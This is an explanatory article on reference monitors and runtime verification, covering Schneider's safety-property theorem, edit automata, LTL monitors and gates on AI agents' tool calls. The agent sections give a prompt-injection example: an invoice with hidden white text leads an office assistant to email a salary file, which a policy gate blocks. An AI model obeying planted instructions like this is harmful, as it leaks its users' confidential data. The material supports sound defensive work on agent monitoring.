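# Runtime verification and reference monitors for machine learning systems

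## What reference monitors and runtime verification are

A reference monitor is a small, trusted component that checks every security-relevant action of an untrusted program against a policy before the action takes effect. Runtime verification is the branch of formal methods (the mathematical study of whether programs are correct) that turns written specifications into programs that check a running system. The two ideas developed separately, reference monitors in military computer security around 1970 and runtime verification in a research community named after a workshop founded in 2001, but they share most of their concepts. Both start from a policy, a statement of which behaviours of a system are unacceptable. Both also use a monitor, a component that checks a trace against the policy as the trace unfolds, where a trace is the sequence of relevant events in one run of the system, such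 as files opened, messages sent and payments made.

Runtime verification in its basic form only detects violations, while a reference monitor checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it. A monitor that works this way is called a gate. Engineers now attach both kinds of monitor to machine learning systems, including image classifiers, vehicle controllers and assistants built on language models.

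### The malicious user

The classic account of the reference monitor is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson wrote it with a panel of specialists for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer holding both secret and ordinary files. At the time, the Air Force either cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine or bought separate machines. The panel guessed that a technical solution might cut the cost of running such systems by 20 to 40 percent.

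Security was easy on older computers because they served one user at a time and operators could isolate each job. Time-sharing put several users' programs into main memory together. Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, the more detailed companion volume, how this replaced visible manual controls with "logical and intangible program controls". Those controls protected tolerably well against accidents but not against what the panel called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to break the system from within. Such a user looks for a flaw in the operating system and exploits it to gain supervisory control, which gives him access to every file on the machine.

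Defences had to be part of a system's design, because repairing flaws as they turned up was not enough. The Air Force's contemporaries already used "tiger teams" to attack systems, and every team known to the panel had got in. Anderson argued that even if a team failed, the system's security would remain unknown, since a different team might have found a hole.

The design that the panel favoured begins with a division of the system into subjects, which act (users and their programs), and objects, which subjects act upon (files, devices, other programs). A table lists, for each subject and object, the permitted kinds of access: read, write, execute. The reference monitor checks every reference that any program makes against this table. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

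1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must invoke it every time, for every program.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The companion volume sharpens the third requirement. "Small enough" there means that someone can prove the mechanism correct.

The Honeywell 635, a machine of the period, shows how the three requirements work together. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But to read or print anything, a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, which breaks the second requirement. Treating GCOS III as the checking mechanism would break the third, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Attackers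 had also penetrated the system several times, which suggests that it didn't meet the first requirement either.

Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The whole apparatus is usually called the trusted computing base. It includes all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold, and is generally larger than the monitor. Anderson's concept also assumes that the hardware works, the communication lines are protected, nobody can physically alter the machine, and the system has correctly identified its users. Even a flawless monitor can't enforce the policy correctly for a user the system has misidentified.

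### Four design principles

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Four of them come up often in work on monitors.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should operate with only the permissions the job needs. It limits the damage from an error, and when somebody misuses a permission, only the programs that held it need an audit.

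Complete mediation restates Anderson's second requirement, that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify who made each request. A common shortcut is to skip the check if the same request was allowed last time, but this is suspect because the permission may have changed since then.

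Economy of mechanism is the principle that a design should be as simple and small as possible. It matters particularly for security because normal users never try to bypass a check, so they don't discover an unwanted path around it the way they discover ordinary bugs. Somebody has to find the path by reading the code line by line, which works only when the code is short.

Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions usually locks out someone with a right to enter, who complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

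Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as laws, and that a design that breaks one should be reviewed carefully. They also cautioned that a strong mechanism in one place can create false confidence in the whole system.

### Checking the run that happens

Anderson wanted proof that the monitor is correct. He could not have asked for the same proof of the user's program, because the user was free to write any program. Runtime verification also avoids having to prove the program correct, and it covers a wider range of properties. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The check applies to a single run, not to every run the system could produce.

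Model checking and theorem proving are two ways to prove a system correct before it runs. In model checking, an engineer builds a model of the system and an algorithm searches every possible run of the model for a violation. In theorem proving, people construct a mathematical argument that the program is correct, mostly by hand. Both can show that a violation will never happen, at least in the model, while runtime verification cannot because it checks only what the system has done so far.

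In return, runtime verification has a much easier problem to solve. The notation ⟦φ⟧ denotes the set of executions that a property φ allows. A model checker must decide whether all runs of the model lie inside ⟦φ⟧, while a monitor must decide whether one finite execution *w* is a member of ⟦φ⟧. When nondeterministic finite automata (abstract machines with finitely many states and a choice of moves) describe these sets, the inclusion question is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the automata. The membership question is NLOGSPACE-complete, and fast algorithms exist for it. Model checking is also prone to state explosion, in which the number of states grows beyond what a computer can store, whereas a monitor keeps only a limited history of a single run.

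Testing is closer to runtime verification, since it also examines only some runs. Testers choose inputs in advance and compare the results with expected outputs, whereas a monitor checks the system on whatever inputs it receives. Developers normally generate the monitor from a general specification instead of writing down expected outputs. Leucker and Schallhart call this passive testing, and note that leaving a monitor in place after release amounts to testing forever. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues write in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the method gives very precise information about the monitored run "at the price of a limited execution coverage".

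A monitor works from observed events, so it can also watch a black box, a system that nobody has modelled and whose source code may be unavailable. But a monitor for a black box can judge only policies about things that show up in the trace. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which an error is invisible and a certain visible event occurs only after it. An observer can infer the error from that event only with a model of the system.

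### Why this appeals for learned systems, and where it falls short

A neural network is nearly a black box. Training sets a very large number of numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and reading them tells an engineer little about what the network will do with the next input. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list the assumptions of traditional safety engineering that such systems undermine: deterministic behaviour that testers can rely on, a well-defined operating environment, a human to fall back on, and a complete specification before operation starts. A monitor avoids relying on several of these assumptions because it can check the network's output without knowing how the network produced it.

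Rueß and Burton's example is an automatic emergency brake for a car. Let *S* be the set of situations known to be safe and *EB* the effect of the braking manoeuvre. The requirement is *EB(S) ⊆ S*, which means that braking that starts in a safe situation must end in one. Engineers can avoid having to prove this about a learned controller by building a conventional, well-understood controller next to it, and a monitor that checks each action the learned controller proposes. If the action would leave *S*, a switch hands control to the conventional controller. The monitor, the switch and the conventional controller are all ordinary software that can be verified by ordinary methods, and the learned controller no longer has to be correct for the car to be safe.

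Runtime verification needs a written specification *S*, and there usually isn't one for the central task of a learned system. Engineers use machine learning mainly for tasks where a concise specification is "difficult, if not impossible" to write, as Rueß and Burton put it. Their example is translation between languages. Similarly, nobody has a formula for "this image contains a cyclist", so developers collect labelled examples and train a network to reproduce the labels. The data take the place of the specification.

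People can specify conditions around that task, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. Checking even these conditions may depend on the component they are meant to guard against. The car's monitor needs distances to other objects, and in many vehicles a neural network supplies them. If the network misses a cyclist, the monitor will find a safe distance to every object on its list and approve the action. The network is therefore part of the trusted computing base, though it is neither small nor verified.

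### Agents, and an example to follow

Language models raise the same difficulty. A language model is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it has received. It cannot open a file or move money on its own. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions towards some goal, usually many in a row. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a function and its arguments, such as `transfer(to, amount)`. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads each call, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is continuing.

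That last step creates an opening for attack, because the results of tool calls include web pages, documents and emails written by strangers, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as its user's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this data to change what the model does. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the salary file to a certain address. The attacker only needs to get the model to read a text, whereas Anderson's malicious user needed an account and some programming skill.

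The basic idea of a reference monitor also applies to AI agents, because a proposed tool call is a discrete event that a monitor can examine before the harness runs it. Developers are now building such monitors. *Tether* (2026) presents a verified policy engine for monitoring agents, and *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language with a verified core for authorizing their actions.

One imaginary agent will serve as an example throughout. It is an office assistant that handles files, email and payments for an employee of a small firm, under four policies:

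- (A) The assistant sends no message outside the firm after it has read a confidential file.
- (B) Its transfers to any one recipient total at most $500 a day.
- (C) It sends no email containing personal data to an address that is not on the approved list.
- (D) A confirmation eventually follows every payment.

Policy A adapts an example from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which worked out what monitors of this kind can do. Schneider's version forbids any send operation after a file read. The other three policies come from Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which follows an email and payments assistant much like this one.

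Suppose the assistant opens the salary file and then, prompted by the doctored invoice, proposes to email it to a stranger. A gate for policy A only needs to record whether the assistant has read a confidential file. Because the assistant has, the gate refuses the email, without needing to determine whether the model was deceived. It would also refuse a harmless note telling a supplier that the employee is running late, because the policy forbids a sequence of events rather than the leak it was meant to prevent.

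Policy B takes more memory because it requires a running total for each recipient, which resets to zero every day. If the plumber has already received $300 that day and the assistant proposes another $250, the total would be $550, so the gate refuses the second transfer. Ray adds that the date must come from a trusted clock, because otherwise anyone who can change the date could reset the totals. The conditions in A and B are explicit predicates, meaning that code can decide them exactly from the event, provided that the firm has labelled its confidential files.

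Half of policy C is of that type, since a program can look up an address in a list. The other half is a semantic predicate, a condition on meaning. A pattern search will catch a passport number but not "Anna is away until her operation on the 14th", which is personal data about health. To recognize sentences like that, a gate has to use a learned judge, a trained model that estimates whether the condition holds and is sometimes wrong.

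Policy D is the hardest of the four to monitor, although it looks the simplest. If no confirmation has followed the plumber's $300 by evening, the assistant has not yet broken the policy, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the confirmation may come tomorrow. The same is true on every later day.

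## Which policies a monitor can enforce

Policy D is a problem for a monitor because a missing confirmation may still arrive at any point. This is one case of a general limit on monitors that Schneider established in 2000. His theorem covers monitors that observe the steps of a running program and terminate it when the next step would violate the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls, and most protection mechanisms in operating systems and hardware work this way. The theorem excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's text and so learn about all of its possible runs. It also excludes tools that rewrite a program before it starts.

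### Why only safety properties

Schneider defined a policy as a predicate on sets of executions, where an execution is the trace of a whole run and may be infinite. A program satisfies a policy if the predicate is true of the set of all executions the program could produce. He deliberately kept monitors out of the definition, because limiting policies to what monitors can check would have made the theorem circular.

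Three facts about monitors limit which policies they can enforce. Below, *P* is the policy, *E* is the set of executions a program could produce, and *σ* and *τ* are single executions.

1. A monitor observes only the execution that is happening. The policy must therefore come down to a test *p* on single executions, with *P(E)* true exactly when *p(σ)* is true for every *σ* in *E*. Schneider calls a policy of this form a property.
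2. A monitor cannot observe the future. If a finite execution *τ* fails the test, the monitor can't let it through in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might stop at that point. So if *p(τ)* is false, *p(τσ)* must be false for every continuation *σ*.
3. A monitor has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. If *p(σ)* is false, *p* must already be false for some finite beginning of *σ*.

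If an execution violates the policy, some finite beginning of it fails the test, because the monitor must reject in finite time. Every continuation of that beginning fails too, because the monitor can't use future events to decide. A policy is a safety property, often paraphrased as "nothing bad ever happens", if every violation has a finite beginning that no later event can repair. Schneider's monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties.

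A monitor cannot enforce Policy D, whether or not it treats an unconfirmed payment as a violation. If a run ending in an unconfirmed payment counts as a violation, the monitor has to reject a run that a later confirmation could have repaired. If such a run counts as acceptable for the time being, the monitor cannot catch an assistant that pays the plumber and then reads files forever, because the infinite run violates the policy but no finite beginning of it does. Policy D is a liveness property, which means that it requires something good to happen eventually and that no finite beginning of a run can violate it permanently.

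Safety properties are easy to combine, because several monitors running side by side together enforce all of their policies. The firm can therefore give policies A and B separate monitors. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one, since ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property. But it also stops some runs that the weaker policy permits, and in the extreme case it stops all of them.

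### Access control and information flow

Access control, which Anderson's table of subjects and objects expresses, is a safety property. A trace violates the policy once it contains an attempt at an operation that the table does not permit, and nothing that follows can undo the violation.

Information-flow policies, which restrict what an outsider can infer about a secret from the system's behaviour, are harder to enforce. Suppose the office assistant has read that the firm will close a branch, and it offers Thursday when a supplier asks for a meeting. The supplier learns nothing if the assistant would have offered Thursday anyway, but can work out the secret if the assistant offers Thursday only when a branch is closing. The trace is the same in both cases, which differ in what the assistant would have done in runs that never took place.

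Schneider gives a short formal version of this argument, based on a 1994 proof by McLean. If a set of executions satisfies a property, every subset does too, because each execution passes the test on its own. This is not true of information flow policies. In the set of all conceivable executions, every value of a secret *x* occurs with every value of a visible *y*, so *y* reveals nothing about *x*. In the subset where *x* and *y* are equal, *y* reveals *x* completely. An information flow policy is therefore not a property, and no monitor of this kind enforces exactly that policy.

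Monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter safety property as a substitute for the no-leak policy itself. Policy A is one such substitute, so it also stops the harmless note to a supplier. Policies that use provenance, the record of which sources influenced a value, can stop fewer harmless messages, but they are still substitutes.

### Policy A as a two-state machine

Schneider also introduced the security automaton, a notation for safety properties. It has a countable set of states, some of which are initial, a set of possible events, and a transition function *δ* that gives the states the automaton may move to from a state *q* on an event *s*. Because there may be several such states, the automaton keeps a set *Q′* of current states. When it reads *s*, it replaces *Q′* with the union of *δ(q, s)* over all *q* in *Q′*. It rejects the trace if *Q′* ever becomes empty and otherwise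 accepts it, even if it is infinite.

Two states are enough for policy A. In the state "clean", the assistant has read no confidential file. The machine stays there on every event except a confidential read, which moves it to the state "exposed". In "exposed" it stays put on every event except a message to someone outside the firm, for which it has no transition. The doctored invoice from the earlier example then leads to a run like this:

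| Event the assistant proposes | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Email the plumber to fix a date | clean | clean |
| Open the salary file | clean | exposed |
| Pay the plumber $300 | exposed | exposed |
| Email the salary file to a stranger | exposed | none, so the machine rejects |

To enforce the policy, a monitor runs the automaton in step with the program. Before each event, it checks whether the automaton has a transition for that event from its current state. If so, the monitor allows the event and updates the state; otherwise, it terminates the program.

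Schneider also considered monitors that, instead of terminating the program, notify it that a step was refused and let it try another. Adding this option does not change which policies a monitor can enforce. A monitor that could not terminate the program would enforce fewer policies, because under some safety properties a program can reach a point where no further step is allowed.

Other policies need more states. For access control, the state is the access table, a set of triples that each give a subject a right to an object. The automaton has a transition for an operation only if the operation's triple is in the set, and granting or withdrawing a right changes the set. Policy B needs a running total for each recipient. A security automaton may have infinitely many states, although a real monitor has finite memory. Schneider gives an example of a policy that would eventually exceed any finite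 memory, which requires a variable to equal, at every step, the sum of all its earlier values. He did not expect real security policies to need anything like that.

In practice, the events in the automaton may not match what happens in the system. The automaton for "no send after a file read" captures the intended rule only if its predicate for sending covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In the run above, the automaton allows the $300 payment after the assistant has read the salary file, even though the reference line of a bank transfer can carry a salary figure just as an email can.

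### A monitor cannot stop the clock

The theorem shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but the monitor cannot enforce all of them. Schneider's counterexample is an availability policy due to Gligor, under which nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because once someone has waited too long, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. But the monitor can only stop the program, and time still passes when the program is stopped. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no steps.

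Adding a deadline therefore does not make policy D enforceable. "A confirmation follows every payment within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a monitor can only detect a violation as soon as it happens, not prevent it.

Another of Schneider's examples suggests a different repair. Once a customer has paid, a seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule because any other action violates it immediately. The equivalent rule for the assistant would be that after a payment it takes no other action until it has sent the confirmation. The assistant then couldn't move on to other work and forget the confirmation, but, like the seller, it could still comply by doing nothing.

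### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's monitors either accept an action or end the run. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked how much more a monitor could enforce if it could edit the stream of actions. Their definition of enforcement has two parts. Soundness means that every trace the monitor lets through satisfies the policy. Transparency means that the monitor leaves a trace that already satisfies the policy unchanged, or at least preserves its meaning. Both are necessary, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound for any policy that permits doing nothing, and one that allows everything is transparent for every policy.

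By this standard, monitors that can only accept or halt enforce exactly the computable safety properties that the empty trace satisfies. The empty-trace condition excludes only the safety property that every trace violates, which no monitor could enforce because any output would violate it.

The edit automaton is the more powerful monitor. For each action that the program attempts, it can suppress the action or insert one of its own. This lets it treat a sequence of actions like a database transaction. It withholds and records the actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then releases them together once the whole sequence is acceptable. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), an earlier technical report, illustrates this with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes an apple, a monitor that can only accept or halt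 risks either letting the apple go unpaid for or stopping a customer who was about to pay. An edit automaton suppresses the "take" action until the customer pays, then outputs both actions.

Edit automata can enforce all computable renewal properties that the empty trace satisfies. A renewal property is one where an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. Edit automata can enforce these properties because, in an acceptable run, the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release all the actions it has withheld. In an unacceptable run, such points eventually stop coming, and the monitor never releases the remaining actions. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

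Whether policy D is a renewal property depends on its wording. If one confirmation covers all the payments before it, nothing is outstanding after each confirmation, and the monitor can release its list. If the confirmation never comes, the payments on the list never leave the firm, so the output still satisfies the policy.

Suppose that each payment needs its own confirmation, and that the assistant makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, makes payment 4, and so on forever. It confirms every payment eventually, so transparency requires the whole run to pass. But from the first payment on, at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so the monitor can never release the list as it stands. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern for programs that open and close several resources. A monitor could instead pair each payment with its confirmation and release the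 pairs, but this changes the order of the actions, so it is transparent only if the order does not matter.

A bigger obstacle is that holding back a payment may prevent the confirmation. A confirmation from the plumber's bank will never arrive if the bank has not received any money. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to have sent it. It also cannot safely delay an action whose effect depends on the time, or insert one that requires a secret key it lacks. An edit automaton for policy D therefore works only if the assistant produces the confirmation itself, without an answer from outside.

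The 2003 report had already examined monitors that may not delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement "precise" if the monitor passes on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. If the program can produce any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can precisely enforce only safety properties. This is because the monitor must change any finite trace that violates the policy, and if some continuation would have made the trace acceptable, that change spoils a compliant run. So no such continuation can exist, which makes the policy a safety property. If every run ends and the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any computable property by holding actions back until the sequence so far is acceptable. The ability to insert and suppress actions therefore gives edit automata extra power only when they may delay actions.

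The policies a monitor can enforce also depend on whether the program can produce any sequence of actions. Suppose a tool has edited a program so that it closes all its files before it exits. A simple monitor can then let the program open a file, even though the policy requires every file to be closed by the end, because the edit guarantees that the file will be closed. There is no such guarantee about a language model's next tool call, so a monitor for an agent can't assume that later calls will satisfy the policy unless the harness ensures it.

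### Violations that no program can detect

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, corrected problems in the earlier account of monitors by considering what programs can compute. For example, the rule that the assistant must never start a script that would run forever is a safety property, because the violation happens when the assistant starts the script, and nothing later repairs it. But no program can decide for every script whether it would run forever, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. A monitor therefore needs both a safety property and a procedure that decides, for any finite trace, whether the trace is still acceptable.

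Hamlen and his co-authors also compared monitors with static analysis and program rewriting. According to the summary by Ligatti and colleagues, static analysis, which checks a program before it runs, can enforce exactly the properties of programs that an algorithm can decide. A monitor that also has access to the program's text can enforce strictly more. The policies that program rewriting can enforce do not match any class in the arithmetic hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by how far they are from being decidable.

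### Events a monitor can only observe

Schneider treated the clock as a special case. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, built it into the theory by dividing events into controllable and observable ones. A monitor can prevent a controllable event, such as an outgoing message, by stopping the system before the event happens. It can detect but not prevent an observable event, such as a clock tick or an administrator's change to a user's role.

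This division lets them state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, which Schneider's were not. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when all of the following hold:

- Every violation has a finite beginning that no later event can repair, and that beginning does not end in an event the monitor can only observe.
- A program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one.
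- The empty trace complies with the policy.

A monitor can observe some events but not prevent them, so it cannot enforce every policy that is a safety property in the ordinary sense. It can enforce a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. Although it cannot prevent failures or clock ticks, only a login would violate the policy, and the monitor can block logins. A policy that requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops in the meantime, is also a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the trace still complies, so the monitor must accept it. A fourth tick would then violate the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

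The same test works for the office assistant. Policy A passes even if confidential material reaches the assistant in a way the monitor can't prevent, such as an email from a colleague. As long as the monitor records the arrival as a confidential read, it can refuse the next outside message. The 24-hour version of policy D fails because the passage of time completes the violation, and the monitor can't prevent that.

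Another of their examples applies to agents that may have to reverse their changes. After a failure, a system must undo its earlier steps in reverse order before it continues. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur during the undoing.

Basin and colleagues also studied how hard it is for an algorithm to decide whether a policy is enforceable. The problem is PSPACE-complete for policies given as finite automata, so an algorithm exists but may be slow on large policies. For policies given as pushdown automata, which add a stack of unlimited depth, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

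### Gates on irreversible tool calls

A language-model agent's tool calls often combine the difficulties above. An email cannot be unsent, and the agent usually needs the result of one call before choosing the next, so a monitor has limited ability to delay actions. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint from July 2026, gives a theorem for gates under these conditions.

For each proposed call, the gate receives the call, the history of calls that have already taken effect, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. It then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. Under Ray's strict version of transparency, if the agent's proposed run is compliant, the gate must let every call through unaltered at the moment the agent proposes it. This resembles the "precise" enforcement of 2003.

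The theorem models the gate as an automaton with finitely many control states, registers that store values such as an address, and counters attached to particular values, for example one for each recipient and day. The model can therefore handle tool calls whose arguments have infinitely many possible values. A good prefix is a finite trace that some continuation could still make compliant. The theorem applies to any policy that at least one trace satisfies, and states that such a gate can enforce the policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind can recognise its good prefixes.

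One direction of the proof is by construction, starting from an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The gate runs this automaton alongside the agent and blocks a call exactly when the call would take the automaton into a rejecting state. The trace of completed calls therefore always remains a good prefix, which is enough for soundness if the policy is a safety property. Every prefix of a compliant run is also good, so the gate never blocks a call in such a run and is therefore transparent.

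Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties, and policy D shows why. Suppose that a gate enforces policy D, and that the agent pays the plumber and then reads one file after another without end. At every step, the run so far is identical to the beginning of a compliant run in which the confirmation comes next. Transparency requires the gate to allow every call in that compliant run, and the gate decides from the history alone, so it must allow the same calls here. The gate therefore allows the entire run without a confirmation, so it is not sound. The same argument works for any policy that is not a safety property, because every such policy has a violating run whose finite beginnings all have compliant continuations.

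It remains to show that an automaton can recognise the good prefixes. We can build one that runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace at the first call the gate does not allow. A good prefix has a compliant continuation, so a transparent gate lets it through. Because the gate is also sound, the automaton rejects any other trace at the first call that makes compliance impossible.

The preprint's proof contains a slip in the step about soundness. Ray defines a sound gate as one that never lets through a finite trace that no continuation could make satisfy the policy. Policy D has no such traces, so under this definition a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it, contrary to the theorem. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite trace that the gate lets through to satisfy the policy, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues. The conclusion is also close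 to the 2003 result, so the slip is more a reason to read the definitions carefully than to doubt the theorem. Ray presents the work as building on the classical theory of enforcement, and its main addition here is the treatment of data in tool calls.

A separate proposition establishes that edit automata can enforce every policy these gates can, and some that the gates cannot. Ray's example is a version of policy D in which any later confirmation will do. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation comes, but a gate has to decide at once. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that would have been compliant, and if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come.

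Letting the gate replace the payment does not help, because a different action breaks transparency and an equivalent payment changes nothing. Letting the gate decide at random does not help either. If it must allow every compliant run with probability one, then in the run without a confirmation it must also allow each step with probability one, and therefore the whole run.

The firm can instead have the gate enforce a safety property that limits the harm, such as forbidding a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The gate needs to store only whether a payment is unconfirmed, and the plumber's bank has no deadline. At most one payment can then go unconfirmed forever, though a single slow bank could delay all later payments.

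Policy C raises a different problem. The theorem assumes that the gate's yes-or-no answers come from what Ray calls an oracle, a source that is always right. If an oracle could tell the gate whether an email contains personal data, policy C would be the easiest of the four to enforce, because the gate would need no memory, only the oracle's answer and the list of approved addresses. In practice the answer comes from a learned judge, which can be wrong. If the judge misses personal data in an email to an unlisted address, the gate lets a violation through, and if it flags personal data where there is none, the gate may block a compliant email.

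## How a written policy becomes a running monitor

Runtime verification tools translate a formula into an automaton and update the automaton once per event. For policy A, the result is Schneider's two-state security automaton with one state added. The translation also works for policies that nobody has drawn as an automaton, and it shows when a policy's monitor could never reach a verdict.

### Policies as formulas

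The formulas usually come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. LTL adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula is true or false at each position of an infinite trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. Three operators are enough here:

- G φ ("always φ") is true if φ is true at this position and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ is true at this position or at some later one.
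- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true at this position or a later one, and φ is true at every position before that.

Let `read` stand for opening a confidential file, `send` for a message to someone outside the firm, and `pay` and `confirm` for a payment and a confirmation. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", two of the office assistant's policies become:

- Policy A: G(read → G ¬send)
- Policy D: G(pay → F confirm)

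This version of policy D lets one confirmation cover all the payments before it, because the formula does not record which payment a confirmation belongs to.

### Three verdicts

LTL describes infinite traces, but a monitor has only a finite one. The usual way to bridge this gap is the three-valued verdict that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart set out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. For a finite trace *u* and a formula φ, the verdict is:

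- true, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- not yet known, written "?", in all other cases

One example is the rule that a C++ program should not start parallel threads before it has finished initialising, written as ¬spawn U init. The verdict is "?" until one of the two events occurs. It becomes false if `spawn` comes first and true if `init` does. The verdict can't change after that, so the monitor can stop. If the only verdicts were true and false, a developer couldn't tell a program that has passed the test from one that may still fail it.

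*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) argues that "?" is better understood as the absence of a truth value than as a third one. It needs care partly because the verdict on a combined policy doesn't follow from the verdicts on its parts. Suppose the firm adds a rule that the assistant must eventually write to a supplier (F send), and the assistant opens the salary file before it has written to anyone. Policy A is still "?", since the assistant may never send anything, and the new rule is also "?", since it may yet write. The combined policy is already false, because any message would break policy A and sending none would break the new rule, but separate monitors would not report this conflict.

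### From formula to automaton

Bauer and his co-authors build the monitor in six steps:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often.
3. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace at all from there.
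4. Make exactly the states that pass this check accepting, and treat the result as an automaton for finite traces. It now accepts a finite trace if some continuation satisfies the formula.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each has only one current state.
6. Run the two side by side as a single machine and merge states that behave alike. The output is false when the automaton for φ rejects the trace, true when the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, and "?" when both accept.

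The negation of policy A is F(read ∧ F send), which means that at some point the assistant reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside. After any finite trace, a continuation with a read and then a send satisfies this negation, so its automaton never rejects and the monitor never outputs true. The automaton for policy A itself rejects once a send has followed a read. The finished monitor has three states:

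| Current state | After `read` | After `send` | After any other event | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | exposed | clean | clean | ? |
| exposed | exposed | violated | exposed | ? |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | false |

While the assistant runs, the monitor only has to look up one cell of this table for each event.

The table also shows that a monitor can detect a violation of policy A but can never confirm that the assistant will always follow it. The assistant may still break the policy later, however long it has behaved well. The same is true of every safety property that some continuation of the run could still violate.

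Some tools skip the automaton and rewrite the formula after each event, which is called formula progression. After a `read`, policy A reduces to G ¬send, and if a `send` follows, that reduces to false. Amjad and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that this method gives the same verdicts as the three-valued definition. The proof assumes a simplifier that can, for example, reduce "eventually *a*, or eventually not *a*" to true before any event occurs.

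### When no verdict can come

For policy D, the same construction produces a monitor that always outputs "?", meaning "not yet known". Policy D is a liveness property, so no finite trace can violate it, and none can guarantee that it holds, because the assistant may always make another payment and never confirm it. Neither automaton ever rejects, so every state has the output "?", and the last step merges them all into a single state.

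To describe such cases, Pnueli and Zaks defined a property as monitorable after a finite trace if some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that this definition applies only to a particular trace, and that later work has extended it in two ways. The stricter and more common reading requires a verdict to remain reachable after every finite trace, while the weaker one requires only that some trace leads to a verdict. Policy D is not monitorable on either reading, but Policy A is monitorable on both because a read followed by a send violates it after any finite trace.

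Policies like D are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications, and 43 of them produced the same useless one-state monitor (the paper gives 44 in one place). The other 54 were monitorable in the strict sense. The collection includes policy D's form, "an event P must always be followed by an event Q".

Monitorability covers detecting successes as well as violations, so the monitorable policies are not the same as the policies a gate can enforce. The formula F confirm is monitorable because the first confirmation makes it true, but no gate can force a confirmation to happen. Bauer and his co-authors also give a monitorable formula that is neither a safety property nor the negation of one, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. An endless run of *p* satisfies it and an endless run of *q* violates it, yet the monitor outputs "?" throughout both.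 A long period without an alarm is therefore some reassurance about policy A, whose violations all show up in finite time, but not about every monitorable formula.

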